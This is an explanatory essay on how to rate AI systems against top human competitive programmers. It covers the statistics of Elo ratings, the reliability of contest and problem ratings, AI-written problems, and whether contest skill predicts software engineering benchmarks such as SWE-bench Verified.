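| 3800 | 0.1% |
| 4200 | 39% |
| 4600 | 91% |
| 5000 | 99% |

Every increase in the rating raises the chance, which approaches 100% but never reaches it. The same happens with any number of opponents. For a system that finishes first every time, the probability of its record is

$$L(R)=\prod_i\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_i-R)/400}}$$

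where the product covers every opponent in every contest. Each factor increases with *R*, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood rating. The wins show that the system is strong, but they put no upper limit on its rating.

CodeElo's equation gives the winner of a contest a finite rating only because it sets the expected number of people ahead of the winner equal to the winner's rank of one. The rating therefore depends heavily on the number of contestants. In the earlier example, finishing first against 500 people rated 2000 earned a rating of about 3080. Finishing first against 5,000 such people would earn about 3480, although the system would still not have faced anyone rated above 2000.

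A prior, like the one Zheng's team uses, also produces a finite estimate. The table shows the estimates under three illustrative priors for a system that solves every problem in a set of 3500-rated problems.

| Prior | 5 problems | 12 problems | 50 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1500, standard deviation 500 | 3650 | 3820 | 4070 |
| Mean 3000, standard deviation 500 | 3850 | 3990 | 4210 |
| Mean 1500, standard deviation 1000 | 3920 | 4070 | 4300 |

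Changing the prior moves the estimate by 230 to 270 points, more than solving twelve problems instead of five does. For the same twelve solved problems, the first prior puts the system about level with Benq, and the last puts it above every human rating recorded on Codeforces up to late 2024.

### What a perfect score rules out

A lower bound doesn't need a prior. It answers a more modest question: how low could the system's rating be before a perfect score became implausible? If the problems are independent and all rated 3500, a system rated *R* solves all *n* of them with probability

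$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(3500-R)/400}}\right)^n$$

The second column of the table gives the rating at which this probability is 5%. The third gives the probability for a person with Benq's rating of 3792.

| Problems, all solved | Rating with a 5% chance | Chance for a contestant rated 3792 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3534 | 43% |
| 12 | 3719 | 13% |
| 50 | 3984 | 0.02% |

A system no better than the top-rated human could therefore get a perfect score on five or twelve such problems. Solving fifty out of fifty would be strong evidence that the system was better, and would bring the lower bound on its rating close to the 3990 needed to win half of all contests against the April top ten. Raising that bound to 4500 would take about 950 solved problems in a row.

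Real contests provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. At the 2025 ICPC finals, for example, nearly every team solved the two easiest problems, so solving them adds almost nothing to the bound for a system near the top of the scale.

It is also doubtful that the problems are independent, because problems in one contest often share setters and a style, and a system that knows a technique well may solve every problem that needs it. If the twelve problems came in four groups of three, and solving one problem in a group meant solving all three, they would count as four independent problems, and the bound would drop from 3719 to about 3480. If solving any one of the twelve meant solving them all, the bound would be about 2990.

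The bound also depends on the problem ratings, which are unreliable at the top of the scale. A problem rated 3500 could plausibly belong at 3300, which would lower the bound by the same 200 points.

### Could OpenAI's system have won at AtCoder by luck?

OpenAI's system finished ahead of the twelve human finalists in both AtCoder finals in 2026. If it had been equal to each of them, it would have had a 1 in 13 chance of winning one final and, if the finals were independent, a 1 in 169 chance (about 0.6%) of winning both.

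This makes it unlikely that the system was only as good as a typical finalist. To show that it was better than every human, we also have to rule out that it was only as good as the best finalist, which is harder. A large field can hide this difference. If an AI system and all 330 contestants at the 2025 IOI had been equally good, the system would have had a 1 in 331 chance of coming first, but the contestants were not equally good.

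If a system is as good as the best finalist, its chance of winning depends on how strong the others are. That chance ranges from 1/13, if all twelve finalists are equally good, to 1/2, if only the best finalist is a serious rival. The chance of winning two finals could then be as high as 1/4, so winning both doesn't by itself rule out that the system was only level with the best human in each.

The margins provide evidence that isn't in the rankings. The Decoder reports that only the system solved problems C and E in the algorithm final. If all thirteen entrants were equally good and exactly one of them solved each problem, the chance that the system was the one to solve C would be 1/13. The chance that it was the one to solve both would be 1/169, if the two results were independent.

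Against a single equal rival, the same argument gives a probability of only 1/4 for the two problems, or 1/8 when combined with the heuristic win. The problems also weren't fully independent, because hours spent on D left human contestants less time for C and E. But if a system were no better than the best human, any win would usually be narrow, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the lead in the heuristic final, which Dębiak guessed would take people days to make up.

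Developers can also choose which results to publish. A system with a 50% chance of winning each contest would win at least one of five about 97% of the time. OpenAI published its second place at AtCoder and its sixth place at the IOI in 2025, so it doesn't publish only wins. Outsiders can't tell whether it had private runs that went badly.

### A changing group of human contestants

Codeforces restricts AI use in its rounds, but contestants work at home without supervision. Yao (2026) writes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that the site has no enforced restriction on AI assistance. By contrast, the ICPC and IOI ban AI and supervise their finals in person.

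Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI use in their practice submissions: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. These signs were stronger in later groups of newcomers, but the change didn't closely match the timing of GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release.

Among users whom Yao couldn't link to the ICPC or IOI, those with a stronger pattern after ChatGPT's release gained less rating. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern's strength was associated with gaining about 18 fewer points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users linked to those contests, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

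Yao didn't observe AI use directly, and a careful programmer who tests everything before submitting would leave similar traces. Because the study covers practice, it also doesn't show how many people use AI during rated rounds. But it gives a reason to doubt that recent Codeforces ratings measure unaided human skill.

Undetected AI use can also lower honest contestants' ratings. Suppose someone rated about 2695 competes against 500 people rated 2000 and is expected to finish tenth. If the contestant performs exactly as expected, but another ten people with very low ratings use AI and finish ahead, the contestant places twentieth. Under the Codeforces formula, the contestant loses about 34 points, before the correction that keeps the contestants' combined rating from rising.

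The AI users also push down any model that evaluators insert into these standings, so a model's rating can fall because its opponents have started using better models. They also make problems look easier, because more people solve them, and this lowers the problem ratings that LiveCodeBench Pro relies on. This could partly explain the drop in o4-mini's rating on more recent contests, along with the causes that Zheng and colleagues suggest.

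The absence of strong human programmers has the opposite effect. The IOI is closed to adults, and even the AtCoder finals exclude anyone who skipped the qualifying contests.

Weak opposition in Division 2 rounds is also one reason to doubt Solvita's ratings above 3000. Li and colleagues report that its three versions stayed within 80 points of each other after the sixth round. That agreement doesn't rule out an error from weak opposition, because all three faced the same problems and human standings, and such an error would raise their ratings together.

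### OpenAI's forecasts of its world rank

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025 that o3 was the 175th best competitive programmer in the world, that an internal model was at around 50th, and that OpenAI would "maybe" reach first place by the end of the year. The forum post *We’re doing this new project called Stargate* quotes the talk.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more confident. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025), he said 2025 was the year AI would become better than humans at competitive coding "forever", at least by the benchmarks. He compared this to computers overtaking people at multiplication and chess.

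OpenAI based o3's rank on its estimated rating, and a highly ranked contestant can still be far less skilled than the best one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that OpenAI's methods bring performance to "nearly match the best humans in the world". But o3's rating of 2724 was almost 1,300 points below the highest human rating at the time, 4009. The Elo formula gives it about a 1 in 1,600 chance of finishing ahead of that person. The gap in rating between 50th and first is also larger than the ranks suggest. In April 2026, first and tenth place alone were 379 points apart.

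PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed for now* reports that by July 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson was saying models like o3 ranked "among the top 100 in coding/math contests". The statement also covers mathematics and doesn't specify a ranking, so it isn't clear whether o3's position had improved.

The forecasts for 2025 were partly right. OpenAI's system beat the best human team at the ICPC finals in September, as the company said in the statement Willison quoted. But its systems placed second at AtCoder and sixth at the IOI that summer.

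First place in both AtCoder finals came in July 2026, about seven months after Altman's date, which is close for a forecast he had hedged with "maybe". But this differs from the achievement he described, because winning two finals doesn't give a system a place in a worldwide rating list.

Weil's "forever" claim will take longer to judge. After the 2026 finals, Understanding AI similarly predicted that people had probably had their last realistic chance to beat top AI models. At the ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

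### What evidence would be enough?

To justify the claim that a system is better than every human under contest limits, a developer would have to test one fixed system repeatedly against the strongest active contestants. The contestants would have to compete in person, without AI help, on new problems hard enough that even the system sometimes fails. The developer would also have to announce every contest beforehand, so that it couldn't leave out losses.

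The number of contests needed depends on the claim. A system that is only as good as its best rival has at most a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of winning five contests in a row, so five straight wins would be reasonable evidence that it was better than that rival. If it lost once, it would need to win seven of eight contests for similar evidence, since an equal system has at most a 3.5% chance of doing that well or better.

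To support a claim that the system wins at least 95% of contests, the developer would need 59 straight wins, because a system that wins exactly 95% of the time still has more than a 5% chance of winning 58 in a row. Large winning margins could reduce the number of wins needed, but only with a tested model of how scores vary from contest to contest.

Running a system repeatedly on one set of problems is easier than testing it on many sets, but it shows only how much the system's score varies by chance. Human contestants attempt each set only once, so reruns can't show how much their scores vary. The system that Ficek and colleagues ran at the 2026 IOI outscored the best student, but rerunning it on those problems could not show how often that student would have beaten it on others.

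AtCoder holds its finals once a year, so five algorithm finals starting in 2026 would take until 2030. No developer is likely to enter the same system for that long. The organizers could get an answer sooner by inviting the finalists to stay for several more contests in the same week, with new problems each day.

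## Can people write problems hard enough to measure stronger systems?

Extra contests help measure a system only if each includes problems the system might fail. People write those problems and normally have to solve them first.

### How a problem is made

*AutoCode* describes a system in which a language model writes contest problems. Its developers interviewed eight experienced problem setters, who all said that they often start from an existing problem and add, remove or change a condition. The model works the same way. The developers present one of its problems as good enough for an ICPC or IOI contest.

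The input is a grid of 0s and 1s. The program picks a rectangle of a given size and flips whole rows or columns inside it, turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. A "portal" is a rectangle with 1s along the border and 0s inside, though its four corner cells can be either. The program must find the smallest number of flips that makes a portal anywhere in the grid.

The setter needs an idea that makes a fast solution possible. In this problem, the idea is that a flip changes either none or two of the cells in any two-by-two block, so a block with an odd number of 1s will always have an odd number. In a finished portal, every block except the four in the corners contains two 1s or none, so a rectangle with an odd block anywhere else can never become a portal. If it has no such block, exactly two sets of flips work, and each flips the rows and columns that the other leaves alone.

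The reference solution counts the odd blocks once and reuses the counts, so it needs only a few steps for each rectangle. To check it, the setter writes a brute-force program that tries every combination of flips. The smallest rectangle allowed has five rows and four columns, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A 20-by-20 rectangle has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, so this check works only on small grids. For large ones, the setter relies on the proof about odd and even blocks.

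Independent testers then try the problem and look for wrong or slow programs that pass its tests. The setter also has to estimate how hard the problem is, to decide where to put it in the contest and how many points to give it. This is difficult even for experts such as maroonrk, whom AtCoder names as the writer of the 2026 algorithm final. Problem C in that contest may have been harder than its points suggested.

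### Do setters' own abilities limit the test?

People who set algorithm contest problems normally need a correct solution of their own, to know which outputs are right and whether any program can meet the time limit. So even a perfect score can't show that a system can solve problems the setters couldn't.

The hardest problems people can write are well beyond what people can solve during a contest. Setters can spend months on a problem, ask colleagues for help and abandon ideas that don't work. They can also work backwards from a fact they already know. For example, someone who has noticed that flips never turn an odd block into an even one can invent a puzzle that depends on this. A contestant sees only the puzzle and has to discover the fact while considering many other possible approaches.

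Setters can write problems that nobody solves in time, such as problem C at the 2025 ICPC finals. Another is Codeforces problem 1919H, which no contestant solved during its round, according to the user galen_colin, who later solved it in six to eight hours. A system that solves such problems within the time limit has done what the best contestants present could not, even though people can solve them with more time.

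Setters can also write some problems without knowing a fast solution. Suppose a program must find a route that visits every town on a map exactly once. A setter could draw a route through 1,000 towns, then hide it by adding thousands of other roads. The judge can check any proposed route in a fraction of a second, although the setter may not know a fast way to find one. Such a problem might turn out to be easy for a standard method, or impossible for everyone within the time limit. That risk would be unfair to people with only five hours, but a test for AI systems alone could include a few such problems.

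A more practical difficulty is that contests also have to rank people. If every problem were as hard as 1919H, most contestants would score zero, so setters can include only a few problems hard enough to test the strongest AI systems. At the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, only problems D and E gave OpenAI's system much trouble. The 2026 IOI still left AI systems some room to improve, since the system Ficek and colleagues entered lost 64.6 of the 600 points.

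Some organizers have started to design contests with AI agents in mind. The annual three-day ICFP Programming Contest began on 24 July 2026, soon after the AtCoder finals. Royalty (2026), one of its designers, wrote in *I'm running a programming contest* that it wouldn't be satisfying if people could win by running an unmonitored agent in a loop for 72 hours. The designers therefore invented a two-dimensional programming language called "littleman". Its programs contain little men who carry out instructions by walking over them and exchange data through pipes that the programmer draws.

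The language was invented for the contest, so no model could have trained on old solutions in it, and the layout requires spatial reasoning. Royalty posted an hour after the contest started, so the post doesn't show whether the design worked. Even if people beat AI agents there, the reason might be that the agents are poor at spatial reasoning, not that the problems require harder algorithms. AtCoder's organizers had also tried to favor people in their heuristic final, according to Understanding AI, but OpenAI's system won.

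### Problem ratings at the top of the scale

A problem that nobody solves has no finite maximum-likelihood rating, for the same reason that a contestant who always wins has none. Suppose twelve contestants rated 3400 all fail a problem. This would happen about 69% of the time if the problem were rated 4000, and 99.9% of the time if it were rated 5000. The result suggests that the problem is very hard, but it can't show how hard.

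Codeforces avoids infinite ratings by capping problems at 3500, so two problems with that rating may differ greatly in difficulty, yet a model gets the same credit for solving either. A contestant rated 3792 should have about an 84% chance of solving a problem that really belongs at 3500, but only about a 23% chance of solving one that belongs at 4000.

Problems that nobody solved during a contest don't get consistent ratings. galen_colin found two rated 3500, but 1919H was rated 2000 and 1909I was rated 1900. A commenter on Codeforces mentioned a fifth unsolved problem, rated 2700.

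galen_colin suspects that a single user caused the two lowest ratings. This user keeps a rating below 2300 but starts each contest with the hardest problem and sometimes solves it. The same user was the first to solve both problems after their contests, which could have made them look easy if Codeforces counted those solutions. Remosk (2023), in *How did codeforces calculate the difficulty of the problems?*, suggested a similar explanation for a problem rated 2700 that only three people had solved. With so few solvers, one person whose rating is too low can have a large effect.

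A problem may also go unsolved because few people try it. One Codeforces commenter described a 13-problem team contest in which the leading teams happened to leave an easy problem until late. Weaker teams used the scoreboard to pick problems others had solved, then ran out of time for the easy one. Another commenter thought a problem from that contest should have been rated about 1500, not 2500.

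A user commenting on galen_colin's post suggested raising the cap to about 3700. Second place in a round typically required a performance of 3600 to 3700 when Codeforces introduced the cap, and 3800 to 3900 four years later. A higher cap would help distinguish among problems that a handful of people solve, but not among those that nobody solves.

### Scoring without a known best answer

Heuristic scoring gives a system credit for beating the setters' own solution, as Sakana AI says ALE-Agent did when it won AHC058.

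However, the best possible score on a heuristic problem may be unknown. If the best known solution is already within 1% of the optimum, a far stronger system can improve on it by at most 1%. A small improvement could therefore mean either that progress has slowed or that there was almost nothing left to gain.

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of scoring to a wider range of problems. Of its 156 problems, 107 are adapted from programming contests and classic algorithm puzzles, and 49 come from computer science research. For the first group, people at the level of ICPC finalists proposed changes that would remove the single correct answer, then wrote a scoring program and a reference solution for each problem. Another expert reviewed the result.

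One problem, adapted from the 2025 IOI, gives a list of countries and says which pairs must share a border. The program has to draw a square map on which exactly those pairs touch, and a smaller map is better. The score depends on the map's width divided by the number of countries, a ratio called *R*:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{6-R}{6-R_{\text{ref}}}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The reference ratio is 1.5, from a program submitted at the IOI, and nobody knows whether a better one is possible. The table shows the scores for a map of 40 countries. The last column shows what would happen if someone found a method with a ratio of 1.2 and it became the new reference.

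| Width of the map | Ratio | Score, reference 1.5 | Score, reference 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 50 | 47 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 100 | 94 |
| 48 | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |

Because the maximum score is 100, a system gets no credit for beating the reference, so the benchmark again has a ceiling. Mang and colleagues plan to update the references when models catch up, or to make the inputs larger and the limits tighter. Each change also alters the scores of older systems, so the developers have to rerun or rescore them to keep the comparison fair.

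The references can leave a lot of room. In another problem, the program must discover a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers. It proposes a sequence, and the judge replies with how many positions are right. The human reference needs about 6,000 proposals, and a system that needed 3,000 would get the same score. Each reply has at most 1,001 possible values, so *q* replies can distinguish at most 1,001^*q* orderings:

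$$1001^q \geq 1000! \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \geq 856$$

No method can guarantee success with fewer than 856 proposals. The best possible method may need many more, but a bound like this at least shows how much improvement hasn't been ruled out.

In the 2025 tests, human experts scored 95.41 on the contest-based problems, and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.37 on its first attempt. The reviewers kept a problem only if the human reference was much better than the best model's solution, so this gap doesn't show that people were that far ahead in general. The models also had to answer without running their code.

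Some of the gap was also easy to close. In a problem about packing shapes into a rectangle, GPT-5 often stored its work in an awkward format and produced invalid programs about 30% of the time. When the researchers told it to keep the rectangle in a two-dimensional array, the share of attempts that scored zero fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% scored between 80 and 85.

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a harder successor benchmark, *FrontierCS 2*. They took code that researchers had published with their papers, deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution, and asked AI agents to write something better. An agent passes a task only if its code meets a threshold based on the original code for every measure and every hidden workload. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the 48 tasks, and every agent failed the same 16 tasks.

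This benchmark therefore still separates current systems, but a pass doesn't show how good a solution is. In a task about private database lookups, the model Muse Wonder 1.0 sent far less data than any other passing agent. GPT-6.1 Sol reduced the data by much less but got a slightly higher score. Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's better idea only when they read the code.

### Comparing AI systems by matches, time and cost

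Once systems solve nearly every problem, a direct match can separate them better than a fixed set of problems. Suppose two systems have true ratings of 4000 and 4600, and both attempt twelve problems rated 3500. The weaker one gets a perfect score about 52% of the time and the stronger one about 98%, so they tie with perfect scores about half the time. In a direct match that always produces a ranking, the stronger system should finish ahead about 97% of the time.

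Matches between AI systems work most easily on heuristic problems, where both systems can keep improving their scores unless they reach the optimum. On an algorithm problem that both can solve, the faster system wins. Ratings from such matches compare the systems with each other. Placing those ratings on the human scale would require some of the systems to compete against people too, and to lose often enough for their ratings to be reliable.

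Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty from AI systems' results instead of people's. Mang and colleagues used the FrontierCS 2 results to fit a statistical model that puts agents and tasks on one scale. A task's difficulty is the level at which an agent would pass it half the time, much like a Codeforces problem rating. The median task's difficulty was about equal to the strongest agent's level. But each agent tried each task only once, and the results clearly distinguish only agents whose levels are far apart. The difficulty of a task that every agent fails is also hard to estimate, like that of a contest problem that no person solves.

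A system's solving time can keep improving after its score reaches the maximum. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system needed under an hour for most earlier AtCoder contests but about three hours to solve problem D in the 2026 final. These times suggest that the system was much closer to its limit in the final, which its perfect score does not show.

Time is a fair measure only if the hardware stays the same, because a company can often get an answer sooner by running more attempts in parallel. Cost is harder to reduce this way, but prices change and companies don't always publish what a run costs. The budget can also change which system looks best. In FrontierCS 2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led when each run had a very small budget, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with the largest budgets. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because its recorded costs are minimum estimates.

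### Can models write the problems?

If human setters can't write enough hard problems, AI models might help. AutoCode starts with a random Codeforces problem rated below 2200. A model changes some of its conditions and writes a new statement, a fast reference solution and a slow brute-force program. AutoCode accepts the problem only if the two programs give consistent answers on every test that the slow one can finish. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

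AutoCode also writes the tests. The model produces three validators and tries them on 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule. AutoCode uses the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly, and it chooses the checker in a similar way. For interactive problems, the model introduces small errors into copies of the reference solution, and AutoCode picks the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the largest number of faulty copies.

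The developers compared the verdicts from these tests with official ones in two experiments.

| | Older problems | Recent Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 7,538 | 720 |
| Programs judged | written by people | written by models |
| Agreement with official verdicts | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Correct programs rejected | 14.1% | 1.2% |

The best earlier test suite, HardTests, reached 81.0% agreement on the older problems. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because different models wrote the tests and the programs came from different sources. Even with 98.7% agreement, about 14% of the recent problems had at least one wrong verdict among the 33 programs judged. A contest would need people to check the tests, because a single wrong verdict can change who wins.

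Writing interesting problems was harder than testing them. Expert contestants judged only 3.2% of the model's problems good enough for an ICPC or IOI contest. At that rate, a set of twelve would require about 375 candidates. The model usually combined known techniques or made the solution more complicated to code, and rarely wrote a problem that depended on a new observation.

Models also can't yet pick out the good problems. Quality ratings by OpenAI's o3 had a correlation of 0.07 with the experts' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.71 with each other. o3's ratings also correlated with GPT-4o's, at 0.72, so asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem. The models' difficulty estimates were a slightly better guide to quality, with a correlation of about 0.18.

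Most of these problems would be too easy to test the strongest systems. The new versions were on average 334 rating points harder than the originals, and those that experts considered novel were 498 points harder. A typical novel version of a problem rated just under 2200 would therefore be rated about 2700. A contestant rated 3792 should solve such a problem more than 99% of the time.

In about 4.2% of cases, the model generated a solvable problem that it couldn't solve itself. These problems might be the most useful for measuring stronger systems, but AutoCode discards them because their reference solutions are wrong. Keeping them would require telling them apart from faulty problems, which the developers say takes human experts a great deal of work.

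## Does contest skill predict software engineering ability?

A contestant knows exactly what a program must do, starts from an empty file and gets a verdict within minutes. Software engineers more often change a large program that other people wrote, to meet a request that may be vague or incomplete.

The change itself can be tiny. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a bug report from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so Django accepted usernames that ended in one. The developers fixed this by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

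To fix this bug, a developer has to find the pattern in a large codebase, know how `$` behaves, and notice that a second pattern elsewhere in the file has the same fault. None of this requires a fast algorithm. The bug could also affect security, because two usernames that differ only by a newline may look identical on a web page. If some users already have such names, someone has to decide what happens to their accounts.

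| | Contest problem | Software work |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | complete, with limits and examples | often incomplete, so the developer has to ask or guess |
| Existing code | usually none | often a large program by many people |
| Feedback | the judge's verdict | the team's tests, reviewers' comments, later complaints |
| Afterwards | the contestant can forget the program | other people maintain it, sometimes for years |
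| Security | every input obeys the stated limits | some people send harmful inputs on purpose |

*AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, calls contests an "artificial domain" because contestants always get a complete specification and examples. The post lists this among several reservations about AlphaCode, then sets them aside.

Contestants also practice many skills that software engineers use, such as writing correct code quickly, thinking of unusual inputs and finding their own mistakes. Google once tried to use data to find out whether people who are good at contests also make good engineers.

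### Did contest winners do worse at Google?

Google's Peter Norvig said in a talk that being a contest winner was "a negative factor for performing well on the job", as quoted in *Berkson's paradox* (2015). He suggested that winners were used to hacking together a solution and moving on.

Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest Code Jam, disputes this in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017). According to him, a Google team in the mid-2000s trained a model to predict employees' performance from many features, and taking part in contests got a negative score. The model did not distinguish the winner of a major contest from someone who had lost an easy regional round, so its result was not evidence about winners in particular.

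Furrow also points out that a single feature's score can mislead when features overlap. In an advertising model, for example, "user and advertiser are both in Germany" might lower the predicted chance of a click by 10%, while "user is in Germany and the ad contains a German word" raises it by 20%. The two features often occur together, so the negative score doesn't mean that German ads put off German users.

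Norvig later wrote that the correlation appeared in a small initial data set and went away when Google gathered more data, so the original finding may have been chance. But the main explanation proposed for it, a selection effect, can distort any comparison within an already selected group.

Furrow says that Google gave contests too much weight when hiring in the early 2000s. It hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience.

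Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, including 100 contest winners. The company hires all the winners without an interview. It interviews everyone else, and 80% of the good engineers pass, as do 5% of the others.

| | Applicants | Good engineers among them | Hired | Good engineers among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 240 (27%) | 225 | 192 (85%) |

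Contest winners are more than twice as likely as other applicants to be good engineers. The correlation is negative among employees because the hiring policy required everyone except the winners to pass an interview. If the company had interviewed the winners too, it would have hired 50 of them, and 48 of those (96%) would have been good engineers.

*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) makes the same argument with simulated applicants whose contest skill and job skill are slightly positively correlated. If a company hires perfectly, the correlation among its employees is almost 0.2. If it gives contests too much weight, the correlation becomes negative, and reducing the weight makes it positive again.

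Selection can produce a negative correlation between contest skill and job performance even when a company doesn't favor contests. *Berkson's paradox* gives the example of a hypothetical university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on each and accepts those with a total of at least 150. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread, the university accepts one applicant in eight, and the correlation among those accepted is −0.5, because someone with a low contest score needs a high job score to get in.

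Google's employees were a highly selected group. *Hiring* (Norvig, 2006) describes the company's strategy of hiring only people better than its average employee. Data from such a group can't show how contest skill and engineering skill are related among programmers in general.

Even a clear positive correlation between contest skill and engineering ability wouldn't mean that the best contestant is the best engineer. *Why the tails come apart* explains that the people who rank highest on one trait usually don't rank highest on a correlated trait. Suppose both skills follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. A contestant three standard deviations above the mean in contest skill, at about the 99.9th percentile, would on average be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in engineering, at about the 93rd. That contestant would have about a 4% chance of being at least three standard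 deviations above the mean in engineering too.

The correlation between contest skill and engineering ability in people may not hold for AI models. Someone who becomes a strong contestant has also spent years learning to understand vague requests and work with others, but a model can learn to solve contest problems without that experience.

### Contest and software scores rose together

OpenAI argued in early 2025 that the reasoning skills behind its models' contest results also helped with software engineering. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares the models' contest ratings with their results on two software benchmarks.

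The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request, along with the code as it was before developers resolved it, and has to write the change. Hidden tests check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. For the Verified version, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

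The other benchmark, HackerRank Astra, has 65 project-style tasks that involve several files and common web frameworks. The model gets no public test cases, so developers can't use them to filter its programs as they can in a contest.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified, gain over previous model | HackerRank Astra, solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | 50.9% |
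| o1-preview | 1258 | 8.1 points | 60.9% |
| o1 | 1673 | 8.6 points | 63.9% |
| o3 | 2724 | 22.8 points | not given |

Every newer model did better on every measure reported for it, and o3 had the largest gains in both contests and SWE-bench. But the gains weren't proportional. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the contest rating rose 450 points and the Astra score rose 10 percentage points, while from o1-preview to o1, the rating rose 415 points and the Astra score rose only 3 percentage points.

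OpenAI concludes that better reasoning extends to real-world tasks. This is plausible because contest problems and bug fixes both require following a long argument without losing track of details. But the evidence comes from four models from one company, and each differs from the last in several ways.

If a developer trains each new model on more contest problems and more bug fixes, scores on contests and software engineering will both rise, even if practice on one does nothing for the other. Both scores will also rise if the new model has more general ability. Contest training would not have caused the improvement in software engineering in either case.

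A developer could test whether contest skill predicts software engineering ability by training a model further on contest problems alone and comparing its software scores before and after. OpenAI had a suitable model, o1-ioi, which is a version of o1 with extra training on hard programming problems. But OpenAI's paper compares only o1-preview, o1, o3 and GPT-4o on software tasks.

NVIDIA's contest models would also have been suitable, but Ficek and colleagues tested them only on contest problems and warn that their findings "may not generalize beyond competitive programming".

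### Gold-level contest scores, weaker software scores

Nemotron-Cascade 2, a small NVIDIA model, shows how much contest and software scores can differ. It narrowly passed the gold threshold on the 2025 IOI problems and solved ten of the twelve problems from that year's ICPC finals, though two of the ten took more than 100 submissions each.

Yang and colleagues also tested the model on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands on a computer. The table uses the results they published in March 2026 to compare the model with three others.

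| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Estimated Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1681 | 38.8% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 30 billion (3 billion) | 2320 | 50.2% | 21.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 2212 | 60.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 2181 | 69.2% | 40.5% |

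Cascade 2 has the highest contest rating of the four but does considerably worse than Super and Qwen on both software benchmarks. Its rating is 139 points higher than Qwen's, so it should finish ahead of Qwen in about 69% of contests. Yet Qwen's solve rate on SWE-bench was 19 percentage points higher, and it solved nearly twice as many Terminal-Bench tasks.

Size can explain only part of this. Cascade 2 is a quarter the size of Super but only slightly smaller than Qwen, which uses the same number of parameters per token. Yang and colleagues attribute Cascade 2's weaknesses to its initial training, which gave it less knowledge, and to a lack of reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

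The comparison between Cascade 2 and Nano looks more like OpenAI's results. Both models started from the same pretrained model, and Cascade 2 is better at contests and software tasks. But its developers trained it for both. They fine-tuned it on about 4.2 million contest solutions with reasoning, 514,000 software engineering examples and 490,000 terminal tasks, and later applied reinforcement learning to contest problems and then to software tasks.

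They also measured how well training transferred between two similar kinds of software task. They trained the model to repair code when it was shown the relevant files, then tested it as an agent that had to search the project and run the tests itself. Its score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, or about five more tasks out of 500. If practice at repairing code improves the model's work as an agent so little, a large gain from contest practice seems unlikely, at least for a model that has already been trained on software tasks.

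The selection effect applies here too. Cascade 2 attracts attention because it reached gold-level scores despite its small size, and a model picked for an exceptional contest result will usually look less exceptional on anything else. The four models therefore show that a model with a higher contest rating can be clearly worse at software engineering, but not that contest training harms software skills.

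### Faults in the software benchmarks

These comparisons also depend on the quality of the software tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after an audit of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task was to make a tool use Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. In one case, the tests covered three bugs that developers had fixed together, but the description covered only one.

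Contest tests usually avoid this problem because they check only a program's output and setters write them to match the problem statement. SWE-bench takes its tests from real projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular change.

The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The benchmark therefore had little room left to measure progress.

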